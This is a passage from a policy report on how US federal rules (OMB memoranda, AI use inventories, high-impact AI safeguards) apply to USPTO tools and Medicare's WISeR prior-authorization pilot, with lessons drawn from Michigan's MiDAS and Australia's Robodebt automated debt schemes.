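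The safeguards come from OMB memoranda, which are even easier to change. OMB issued M-24-10 in March 2024, under President Biden. Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explained that this did not cancel what agencies had already done under the order. M-24-10 lasted until April 3, 2025, when OMB's director replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The new memo directed agencies to adopt AI faster but kept the inventory and many of the safeguards. It was still in force in August 2026, when the government's personnel office advised agencies on how to apply it.

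### What an inventory entry contains

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists the fields, though not every use needs all of them:

- the name of the use, the agency and office, the topic and type of AI, and a contact address
- its stage (pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired) and whether it is high-impact
- the problem it should solve, its expected benefits and its outputs
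- the date it went into operation or the pilot began
- whether a vendor or the agency built it, and whether it has security authorisation
- the data used to train or test it, and any demographic variables in the model
- whether it involves personal information, with a link to any public privacy assessment
- whether it includes custom code, with links to any open code or data

For a high-impact use that is fully deployed, the agency also reports on testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, staff training, a fail-safe, appeals and public feedback. Most of these answers are multiple choice, so an agency can report that it tested a tool without giving the results. The inventory has no field for the error rate, which staff use the tool, who approves its output or how often they overrule it.

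The start date is the closest thing here to a rollout record, but a single date would be misleading for a tool like Scout, which reached different staff at different times.

Agencies can report 20 common uses of commercial software, such as writing first drafts, summarising long reports and searching agency information, in a much shorter list. For first drafts, the US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) gives only a "Y", the product name M365 Copilot and a range of 1 to 100 users. An applicant could not tell from this whether a chatbot had summarised a particular case. Agencies must always give high-impact uses their own full entry, so whether a use is classified as high-impact also affects how much the public learns about it.

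An agency may withhold details that the law protects, but it has to publish the rest of the entry. OMB's guidance doesn't allow an agency to leave out a tool just because the public never operates it or because listing it would be embarrassing. USPTO therefore couldn't omit its classification tool on the grounds that it chose to keep the tool's audience small.

The 2025 inventories were due on January 28, 2026, after a government shutdown delayed the original December 2 deadline. Agencies can correct them during the year. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026), for example, was first released in February and revised in May. USPTO could likewise add a new tool to its inventory in the week the tool is released.

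### The test for high-impact AI

Under Vought's memo, AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of these:

- a person's or organisation's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- their access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- their access to critical government resources or services
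- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including high-value property and sensitive government information

The memo does not define "principal basis". The phrase "a principal basis" suggests that a decision can have more than one, so a tool could qualify as high-impact even if an official also relied on other evidence. A footnote supports a narrower reading, because it allows AI to be part of a decision process without being high-impact. A use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

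Agencies must presume that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for a decision or action in any of 15 categories of use. The categories include medical diagnosis, allocating care under public insurance such as Medicare, hiring federal staff and deciding requests for critical federal services. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories does not meet the definition of high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

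M-25-21 also requires agencies to publish a summary of each of these decisions. OMB's 2025 instructions explained how to publish waivers but not these summaries, and the inventory has only a label for uses that an agency presumed high-impact but decided were not. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counted 110 uses with that label. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher who studied the inventory, said that many agencies had justified the label by arguing that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. She called the definition "extremely narrow".

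Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would be clearer, but it could also cover software that only sorts an official's email. M-24-10 had a useful middle option. Its definitions also used "principal basis", but for decisions affecting people's rights, its presumption covered AI that controlled or significantly influenced the outcome. That wording fits a summary that changes what an official looks for much better than "principal basis" does.

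### The seven required practices

An agency must follow seven practices for each high-impact use. The last column shows how each practice might apply if USPTO classified the C* label as high-impact.

| Practice | What the agency must do | Possible use for the C* label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | Test before deployment in a way that reflects real use, and plan for the risks | Compare the software's stars with those of experienced staff |
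| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, benefits, data, costs and effects on rights, then get an independent review and an official's signature accepting the risk | Show that the software does better than the previous process |
| Monitoring | Keep checking for worse performance or harm, where feasible | Track wrong stars in each field of technology |
| Training | Train and assess the people who use the output | Tell every examiner that software adds the stars |
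| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe | Have staff check doubtful stars before routing |
| Remedies and appeals | Give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | Let applicants dispute a star |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate | Ask applicants about misrouted cases |

The impact assessment is probably the most demanding requirement. It must compare the AI with the agency's existing process. The independent reviewer can come from the same agency but cannot have worked on the tool. The agency does not have to publish the assessment. Unlike the US rules, Canada's add duties in steps as a system's impact rises.

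The oversight rule does not require human approval, so an agency could let a tool act first and have people review the results later if it judged that suitable. Phrases such as "where feasible" and "when appropriate" also give agencies wide discretion elsewhere in the rules.

The memo also creates no rights for the public. An inventor could not expect a court to overturn a patent rejection just because the USPTO had skipped the testing. OMB and the agency's own officials must enforce the rules, with some help from inspectors general and the press.

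### Waivers, pilots and the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document the seven practices for their high-impact uses. After that, they had to stop any high-impact use that did not comply, unless it was exempt.

A chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular use if following it would increase overall risks or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must give reasons in writing, tell OMB within 30 days and confirm every year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must publish a summary. If it withholds a use from the inventory, it must still publish the number of waived requirements.

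The same officer must also promote AI. Epley (2025) wrote *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* for the Commerce Department, USPTO's parent, as both its chief information officer and chief AI officer. Someone in that position may find it hard to stop a popular project over a missing test, though the published summaries at least let outsiders judge the reasons.

Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. Where possible, people should be told about the pilot and be able to opt in or out. USPTO's ASAP! pilot would fit this exemption quite well because it was small and voluntary. The 100,000 AI summaries are much harder to describe as a small pilot.

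FedScoop reported that several agencies changed their inventories around the deadline. Some added detail about safeguards, and some removed the high-impact label. Removing the label can be an honest correction, but it also removes the duty to follow the seven practices, so an agency that removes it should publish its reasons.

### What the 2025 memorandum dropped

M-24-10 had separate categories for AI that affected rights and AI that affected safety. Its extra protections for people whose rights were at stake had no full equivalent in M-25-21:

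| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adverse decision | Agency had to notify the person when AI led to it | No duty to notify |
| Human alternative | Person could opt out of the AI where practicable, with some exceptions | No general opt-out, only one for pilots where possible |
| Review and remedy | Human consideration and a possible remedy, where practicable | Human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
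| Discrimination | Separate duties to assess and reduce it | Part of the impact assessment and monitoring |
| Feedback | Agency had to consult affected communities | Agency must offer users and the public a way to comment |

The loss of notice probably matters most, because the inventory can't make up for it. The inventory describes systems rather than individual cases, so a person refused a loan might find the lending agency's scoring tool listed there and still not know whether staff used it on their application.

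The opt-out is harder to assess. It would help someone whose unusual circumstances a model handles badly. But it could also mean a longer wait, and a tired official working alone may make more mistakes than the software. Letting patent applicants refuse a search tool would make little sense, because the tool might find the document that defeats their claim.

### What the latest inventories show

Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025, of which 445, or 12 percent, were high-impact. Reports of how fast the total grew differ because they start from different counts for 2024. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reported a 105 percent increase from an early count of 1,757. OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* listed 2,133 uses by late January 2025, which makes the increase 69 percent.

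Even the lower figure overstates the growth in actual use. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, mainly because the agency changed its reporting rather than its use of AI, its spokeswoman told FedScoop. Without NASA, the total rose by about 51 percent. The total also includes projects still in development and some that agencies have retired.

The high-impact uses are concentrated in a few agencies. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tabulation of OMB's data, found 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs, nearly half of the total. The Department of Health and Human Services had the longest inventory but called only two of its uses high-impact. Differences between the two departments' work probably don't explain all of this gap.

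The reports on safeguards were mostly blank. Of the 445 high-impact uses, agencies reported an established appeal process for 16 and one in progress for 78. They marked appeals as not applicable for 34 and gave no answer for the other 317. They reported completing pre-deployment testing for 45. Agencies only have to answer for fully deployed uses, and some answers may predate the April deadline, so the other 400 were not necessarily untested. But the public can't tell whether an agency left an answer blank because none was required yet or because it ignored the question.

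Watchdogs have also found problems with the records. GAO found incomplete entries in the inventories for fiscal year 2022. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported in September that the Small Business Administration's inspector general had called for an AI governance board and better classification of high-impact uses. Friedler noted that Veterans Affairs had published less about its safeguards for 2025 than for the previous year. This gives veterans less evidence that the department is following them, though it may still be doing so.

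### Whether USPTO's tools are high-impact

AI Analytics' table of agencies with high-impact uses does not list the Commerce Department. The table covers 443 of the 445 high-impact uses, so the whole department, including USPTO, can have at most two.

That is defensible if patents fall outside the definition. The memo's examples of critical services include loans and public housing, which people may need far more urgently than a patent. If "critical" covered every legal right that an agency grants, the word would add little. But refusing a patent plainly has a legal effect, the definition covers companies as well as individuals, and no other agency can grant a patent. A start-up may also need one to attract investors. The office has the better argument on the word "critical", but the question is close enough that the office ought to publish its reasoning.

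If patents do count, the answer depends on the tool:

| Tool | Argument for high-impact status | Argument against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C* label | The office uses it directly to choose the examiner and set the hours | It does not decide whether to grant the patent |
| Similarity Search and DesignVision | A missed document can lead to a wrong grant | Examiners can search in other ways and judge each document themselves |
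| AI summaries | They can shape how an examiner reads a claim | The examiner still has the full application |
| Drafting tools, if USPTO adopts them | The model could supply the reasons for a rejection | The examiner must check and adopt them |

The closest official guidance is an August 2026 memo from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). OPM reasoned that the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision when an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the work. It added that oversight alone doesn't exempt a tool, because the official's own review has to supply the justification for the decision.

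Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer guidance but objected to this conclusion. He told FedScoop that a tool that assesses and recommends candidates can greatly affect who gets the job, yet not be subject to the required safeguards.

OPM's reasoning would cover an examiner who reads every cited passage in a draft rejection and independently decides whether the claim is obvious, but not one who skims the draft and signs it. USPTO can't know which is more common without measuring it, so a drafting tool would be the strongest candidate for high-impact status until the office had that evidence.

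Staff shortages make it risky to assume that human review will be careful, a view that *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reported from an Agriculture Department IT official. If other agencies face the same shortages, they will have trouble defending an exemption that depends on officials redoing the work themselves.

The reasoning fits search tools only in part, because no examiner can review a document that the software left off the list. It fits the C* label least, because the stars normally affect routing before anyone has reviewed them. USPTO's better defence of the label is that routing has too little effect on the applicant. That may be true of most applications, but the office would need to know how often wrong stars left an examiner without the time or expertise that a case needed.

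USPTO could follow the practices without settling any of this. The memo encourages agencies to look for risks beyond the listed categories, and OPM reminded agencies that labeling a tool high-impact does not ban it. The office could adapt its existing appeals. The main extra work would be testing and impact assessment. The inspector general's audit had already found that the office could not tell whether two of its tools would meet their goals.

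USPTO's existing privacy assessments are not a substitute. The Commerce Department's privacy officer signed the *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Patent Search AI (PSAI)* (2026) in March and one for DesignVision, USPTO (2026), in April, but like the one for Scout, both cover privacy, not how well the tool works.

Agencies may also be able to delete some of the evidence. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record, and whether a prompt or summary is a record depends partly on whether the agency relied on it in a decision. Some AI records are "intermediary", which means staff may destroy them once they have made the next version. If a summary leaves out the definition of "transmitter" and USPTO treats the summary as intermediary, staff could destroy it before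 the inventor thinks to ask for it. The office could prevent this by keeping summaries and drafts at least until the appeal period ends.

### New York's repealed safeguards

New York has twice enacted stronger duties than the federal ones, and both times repealed them before they took effect. Its LOADinG Act, signed in December 2024, required state agencies to have meaningful human review and carry out impact assessments when they used automated decision systems for certain functions. Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended* reported that the legislature removed both requirements in February 2025. A second act restored much of this in December 2025 and extended it to local government, but another amendment repealed it in February 2026. The public record doesn't explain why, because the negotiations were private.

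New York State keeps an inventory of AI systems under current law, as described in the Manhattan Institute's *New York’s LOADinG Act*. State agencies must also publish a list of the automated tools they use in employment decisions. Counties, cities, school districts and public universities have to do so only "to the extent feasible". Their lists should describe each tool, its purpose and when its use began, according to the bill published by the New York State Assembly (2026). The first local lists are due by December 30, 2026.

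The protections for public employees remained in every revision. A government body may not use an AI system in a way that displaces staff or transfers their existing duties to the system. These rules expire in July 2028. They may keep a caseworker in the process, but they do not require the caseworker to check the system's output properly, and they give claimants no right to human review.

The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the job protections will stop agencies from using AI to work faster and more cheaply. The Public Employees Federation, a union, called the original law a "rational and thoughtful approach" to managing the workforce. The institute's warning is plausible, since most productivity gains involve moving some work from people to software. But the institute has found no formal disputes under the law so far, and the ban excludes basic automation and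 systems that do not directly affect the public.

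## Medicare's WISeR programme: human sign-off on denials

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, comes in two forms. In Original Medicare, the government pays for each service a patient receives. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers run the plans and routinely require prior authorization, meaning a doctor must get approval before treating the patient. Original Medicare has rarely required it, according to *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research group KFF.

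In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, introduced prior authorization for 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The services include epidural steroid injections, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) announced the scheme, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, as a six-year trial. Six companies, one per state, screen the requests with AI and other software. TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model* lists them as Cohere Health, Genzeon, Humata Health, Innovaccer, Virtix Health and Zyter.

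Software may approve a request by itself, but a clinician must review every refusal. Human approval matters here because allocating care under public insurance is one of the categories in the federal test for high-impact AI.

### From request to payment

Suppose a 74-year-old woman in Ohio has back pain and her doctor recommends an epidural steroid injection. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2025), the request goes through these steps:

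1. The doctor sends the request and medical records to Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, or to the Medicare administrative contractor, a firm that processes Medicare claims and forwards the request.
2. The company checks that the request is complete and within the programme's scope. If the patient's Medicare number is missing, the company can dismiss the request without considering whether she needs the injection.
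3. The company's software and clinicians compare the records with Medicare's existing coverage rules.
4. The company approves or refuses the request, normally within three days, or within two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health.
5. The doctor receives the decision and the patient gets a copy. An approval lasts 120 days, and Medicare pays the claim if the doctor meets the coverage rules and bills correctly.

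The doctor can also give the injection without requesting approval first and bill Medicare. The contractor then holds the payment while the company asks for records, which the doctor has 45 days to send. The doctor may never be paid for the injection already given.

### Who has to approve a refusal

CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) allowed technology to approve requests but required a "human clinician with relevant clinical expertise" to review every refusal. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* gives the aim as "auto-approvals" wherever possible. This division of work is reasonable because a wrong refusal can leave a patient in pain, while a wrong approval mostly costs money, though an unnecessary operation can also do harm.

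| Result | Review by a person | What the doctor can do next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval | None required | Treat the patient and bill Medicare |
| Refusal | A clinician must review it first | Resubmit, or treat the patient and appeal the denied claim |
| Dismissal | No medical review | Correct the request and send a new one |
| Claim without an earlier request | A clinician reviews the records | Appeal if Medicare denies the claim |

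CMS requires the reviewing clinician to have an appropriate licence and expertise relevant to the treatment, but for a first refusal neither requirement clearly calls for a doctor. CMS gave the example of a board-certified orthopedic surgeon reviewing a resubmitted request for knee arthroscopy. The guide also requires specialty expertise when a reviewer discusses a case with the patient's doctor. The guide leaves the exact definitions of these qualifications to the companies' agreements with CMS, which CMS released after the digital rights group EFF sued for records.

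The guide also lets a company refuse a request because of technical errors, but it is not entirely clear whether a clinician has to see those refusals. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires a medical review of every one. The rule does not cover dismissals, so a company could turn away many requests without a clinician seeing them.

### Contesting a refusal

The refusal letter must explain the decision in detail and include instructions for resubmitting the request and asking for a discussion with a reviewer. The company must also suggest clinically appropriate alternatives. The guide's list of required contents does not include whether software recommended the refusal or who reviewed it.

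The doctor can resubmit as often as necessary, perhaps with a missing scan or a record of earlier treatment. With any resubmission, the doctor can request a peer-to-peer review, a conversation with a clinician who knows the condition. The company must try to fit the doctor's schedule and give a decision within 24 hours of the conversation. This is probably the most useful remedy for an ordinary mistake, but the patient can't start it herself and depends on a doctor willing to spend the time.

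She can't appeal the refusal either. Appeal rights begin when Medicare denies a claim, so the doctor has to give the injection first. Before giving it, the doctor must warn her in writing that Medicare may not pay, and she may end up with the bill. The contractor then denies the claim without another medical review, and she or the doctor can appeal through Medicare's ordinary process. A patient who can't afford to risk paying for the injection, or whose doctor won't treat her without approval, never gets a decision she can appeal.

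### How refusals earn money

CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent. For each qualifying refusal, it starts with the average amount Medicare pays for that treatment and related services in the area. It subtracts a discount for claims that Medicare would have denied anyway, takes 25 percent of the rest and adjusts the result for quality. The 25 percent rate comes from the current guide, though Courthouse News quoted EFF as putting the companies' share at up to 20 percent.

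If the average is $1,000 and the discount is 3 percent, the company earns nothing for an approval, but for a refusal it earns $242.50 with a good quality score and $218.25 with the worst.

Critics argue that this gives companies a reason to refuse requests. A consultant quoted in Think Global Health's *AI Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* called it a "structurally biased compensation design". The company employs or hires the clinician who must approve the refusal, so the same incentive could affect how much time and independence the clinician gets.

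CMS replies that several safeguards make wrong refusals unprofitable:

- It audits decisions against Medicare's coverage rules, and poor results lower the quality score.
- A company gets one payment per patient and treatment, however many times the doctor resubmits, and bears the cost of every review.
- A company earns nothing if it approves the request on resubmission within 120 days, and must repay the money if a later appeal succeeds.
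- CMS can withhold payments, demand a corrective action plan or remove a company from the programme.

The rules on reversals are a strong safeguard only when the doctor persists. If the doctor gives up, the company earns as much from a wrong refusal as from a right one unless an audit catches it. The quality score is a weak deterrent by itself. Suppose a company makes 9,000 correct refusals at $242.50 each, earning $2.18 million. If it adds 1,000 wrong ones that nobody overturns and drops to the worst score, it earns the same amount from 10,000 refusals at $218.25 each. Beyond that point, each additional wrong refusal increases its income. The main deterrent to refusing too much therefore has to be the threat of removal, which depends on how many cases CMS audits.

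A planned exemption for reliable doctors creates a similar problem. Doctors who make at least ten requests and win approval for 90 percent of them could skip the process, and the company could no longer earn money by refusing their requests. Refusing two out of ten would keep a doctor in the programme.

CMS has a serious case for reviewing these treatments. Original Medicare pays doctors for each service, so doctors also have a financial reason to recommend too many. CMS cites an estimate that Original Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. It also cites an evaluation of prior authorization for repeated, non-emergency ambulance trips, which found no increase in emergency care, hospital stays or deaths. This finding is better evidence than a fall in spending, which could come from refusing care that patients needed. But CMS describes WISeR's payment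 method as new, so the ambulance results can't show whether companies review fairly when they earn money from refusals.

### Results from the first year

Much of the public evidence about WISeR comes from EFF's lawsuit. In its *FOIA Request* (2026) of January 29, EFF asked for the companies' agreements and for tests of accuracy and bias. It sued in March, then published about 1,000 pages in September and a second batch on October 27. The case is about access to records, so it won't settle whether the programme is lawful.

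According to EFF, two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. These figures don't show that the refusals were wrong, because CMS chose treatments it considered prone to waste and many doctors were new to the paperwork. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that CMS officials gave similar reasons for a gap with Medicare Advantage and expected approval rates to improve as doctors learned the documentation rules. Their explanation is plausible, but patients who qualify for a treatment still have to wait if they are refused over a missing document.

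The approval figures are hard to interpret too. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and not fully tested. CMS kept the start date, and the company said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. A high approval rate in Ohio during that period would not measure how well the tool worked.

The evidence of delay is stronger. Internal status reports show companies missing the three-day limit on a significant number of requests, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. An Ohio provider reported waiting more than six weeks for a tracking number that should take 24 to 36 hours, according to the guide. *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*, from the critical newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, described a Washington patient who needed more than two months to overturn an incorrect refusal.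 Unhappy people are more likely to complain, but *Delays, tech failures abound in CMS' WISeR AI prior auth pilot* (Muoio, 2026) also used the agency's own documents to report delayed approvals and miscommunication.

PYMNTS attributed some of the delays to failures in Ohio's online portal and billing mismatches in Arizona, so AI was not necessarily the cause. Requiring a clinician to sign off on refusals does not help when a request is stuck in a portal.

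CMS noticed some of the problems early. Hanson reported in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that between January and March it wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of refusals. It ordered Virtix to produce a corrective action plan after the company missed its deadlines. This is how oversight should work, except that the public couldn't read the letters until the October release. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) argued in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* that the records showed the need for stronger legal limits on automated government decisions.

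Congress has not changed the programme. In May, GAO issued a decision (reproduced by congress.wiki, 2026) about the CMS notice and the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. Democrats then tried to end WISeR, but the Senate rejected the attempt in a party-line vote on July 16 (Olsen, 2026).

### What the approval rule leaves out

In June, Democratic lawmakers had asked CMS for figures on dismissals, audits, and waits and reversals in peer-to-peer reviews, as Olsen (2026), in *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*, reported. Much of what an outsider would need to judge the reviews still seems to be unpublished:

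| Figure | Public information |
| --- | --- |
| Refusals | Early totals for two companies |
| Late decisions | Partial figures in status reports |
| Dismissals | No full count known |
| Refusals reversed after resubmission or discussion | No overall rate known |
| Appeals won | No overall rate known |
| Accuracy found by CMS audits | None known |
| How often clinicians reject the software's recommendation | None known |

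The last figure matters most for the approval rule. Suppose the software at each of two companies recommends refusing 1,000 requests. Clinicians at the first company approve 100 of them anyway, while those at the second sign all 1,000 refusals. Both companies can truthfully say that a clinician reviewed every refusal. On its website, Virtix Health answers a question about whether AI replaces doctors by repeating the CMS rule almost word for word. Patients can't tell from this answer which of the two companies Virtix resembles.

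CMS may not have this figure either. The metrics it listed for companies to report include how often they reverse a refusal after a doctor resubmits, but not how often a clinician disagrees with the software before the letter goes out. The reversal rate is useful, but it leaves out patients whose doctors did not resubmit. CMS would also need to publish its audit results, because a disagreement rate is hard to interpret without an error rate.

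Patients also can't tell from the rule what kind of software is used. CMS allowed AI, machine learning and "algorithmic decision logic", so one company might use a model that interprets doctors' notes and another a fixed checklist. EFF still says little is known about how the algorithms work, including what data they were trained on.

The usual worry that disclosure would help people game the system is fairly weak here. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider and Supplier Operational Guide* (2025) already lists the documents a doctor needs for each treatment, so anyone who wanted to tailor a request could start there. Companies may have a better claim to protect their code, but publishing an error rate or a count of overruled recommendations would reveal very little of it.

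CMS chose non-emergency treatments for the first year partly to limit the harm from delays. A June 2025 planning document obtained by EFF listed cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions.

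## False benefit debts in Michigan and Australia

WISeR's rules require a clinician to review a refusal before it takes effect. But from 2013 to 2015, Michigan used a computer system to accuse unemployed people of fraud and penalise them without anyone looking at the case. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, demanded money from welfare recipients based on an automated calculation. Both systems applied fixed rules and didn't need machine learning. Many of the errors in both came from spreading a person's income evenly over weeks when the person hadn't earned it.

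### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had good reasons to want better software. The state's auditor general had found that the agency may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). In 2011 the agency and its contractors began developing the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide as many parts of a claim as possible, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

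Court opinions in the *Cahoo* lawsuit describe how MiDAS handled suspected fraud:

1. It compared a claim with records from employers and from state and federal agencies, and flagged discrepancies.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, to answer within ten days, without explaining the reason for the suspicion.
3. It ran the case through a logic tree, a fixed series of if-then rules. Certain answers led to a finding of fraud, and so did failing to answer.
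4. It began collecting the money, which could mean intercepting tax refunds or taking part of the person's wages.

No human being took part in the fraud finding, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019).

MiDAS created some of the discrepancies itself. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained that the system averaged a claimant's income over a quarter and assigned the average to every week, even if the claimant had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of them. For example, if a worker earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven, MiDAS would assign her an income of $600 in every week, and her honest reports of no income would look false.

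Even a real discrepancy doesn't prove fraud, because the claimant or the employer may have made an honest mistake. The questionnaire was supposed to settle this, and included a question about whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information. But MiDAS sent the questionnaires to claimants' online accounts, and people who had found work and stopped claiming had little reason to check theirs. MiDAS treated someone who never saw the questions the same as someone who refused to answer them.

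### What Michigan found when it checked

The agency stopped making automated fraud findings in August 2015, and the state later reviewed the earlier ones. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in less than two years. The state first checked the cases that the computer had decided alone. The Associated Press (2017) reported that this check found an error rate of 93 percent, according to Sander Levin, the congressman who had asked for the review, and that the state reassigned the agency's director. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave results for cases with some staff involvement.

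| Who handled the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer alone | More than 20,000 | 93 percent |
| Computer, with some staff involvement | 14,454 of about 28,000 by May 2017 | 6,872, or 47.5 percent |

The error rate was about half as high in cases that involved staff, but the figures can't establish that staff caused the difference, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random. The cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). The computer-only cases probably included many more people who never saw the questionnaire. If MiDAS was wrong about 93 percent of the people nobody reached and 47.5 percent of the people somebody did, Michigan would have got these results even if its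 staff had never corrected a finding. The 47.5 percent figure also comes from only about half of the cases with staff involvement, and that half may not be a random sample.

The rate for staff-involved cases is alarming in its own right, since nearly half of the fraud findings were reversed. In 72 percent of the reversals, nearly 5,000 cases, the agency had relied on averaged wages even though staff had some part in the case. The agency didn't specify what "some level of staff involvement" meant, so it could have been anything from a phone call to a careful reading of the file.

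By August 2017 the state had reviewed more than 62,000 cases in which people had not appealed a fraud penalty. It reversed about 44,000 of them and began refunding $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). The reversals concerned fraud, so some of these people may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake. If the agency had judged MiDAS by how many people appealed, it would have counted all 44,000 fraud findings as correct.

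### Notice, penalties and the lawsuits

A state audit in April 2016 found that Michigan's unemployment agency needed to explain more clearly why it was accusing people, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The station had found innocent people who had been fined tens of thousands of dollars. Michigan's penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment, so a false claim of a $5,000 overpayment could become a $25,000 debt before interest. The Ford School described people who lost homes and vehicles or could no longer get a mortgage or sign a lease.

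The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency settled a federal lawsuit in February 2017 by agreeing to make its reforms since August 2015 binding, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Claimants waited much longer for compensation. Grant Bauserman and two other claimants had brought a class action in state court, arguing that the agency had denied them due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, but a lower court dismissed the case.

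In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court revived the lawsuit by four votes to three. Its ruling, *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), held that people can win money from the state for a violation of their constitutional rights, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) put the number of workers who could now sue at about 40,000. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October, seven years after it had switched off the automated findings.

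*Cahoo* was a federal lawsuit against individual officials and two of the contractors. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, let the due-process claim against the officials continue. Four years later a divided panel sharply criticised the system but ruled that the agency's leaders should not have to face a jury, according to Ferguson (2023) in *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*. When a computer makes the decision, it can be hard to hold any one official liable. *Bauserman* was more useful to claimants because it let them sue the state itself.

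### How Robodebt created a debt

Australian welfare recipients reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office's figures often covered a whole year. Robodebt divided the tax office's figure evenly across the period and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose someone earns A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and goes on benefit with no other income:

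| Part of the year | Real income per fortnight | Averaged income per fortnight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 fortnights in work | A$1,600 | A$800 |
| 13 fortnights on benefit | A$0 | A$800 |
| Total for the year | A$20,800 | A$20,800 |

Under a simplified version of the benefit rules, a recipient can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and each dollar above that reduces the benefit by 50 cents. The averaged A$800 is A$700 over the allowance, so the system calculates that the person was overpaid A$350 each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights on benefit, that makes a debt of A$4,550, although the person owes nothing.

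The annual total is correct, so a check against the tax records would find no error. Averaging that total gives the right answer for someone whose income never changes, but it was a poor choice for benefit claimants. People often claim benefits because they have lost a job or can only get casual work, and their incomes vary the most.

### Making people disprove the debt

Averaging could have been a reasonable way to pick cases for an official to investigate. Robodebt instead told recipients to explain the difference and raised a debt if they did not provide enough information, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia* (2026). The government did not have to prove what a recipient had earned in any fortnight. The person in the example would need old payslips or bank statements to show which months the income came from. Someone who had moved house,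 or whose employer had closed, might not be able to find them.

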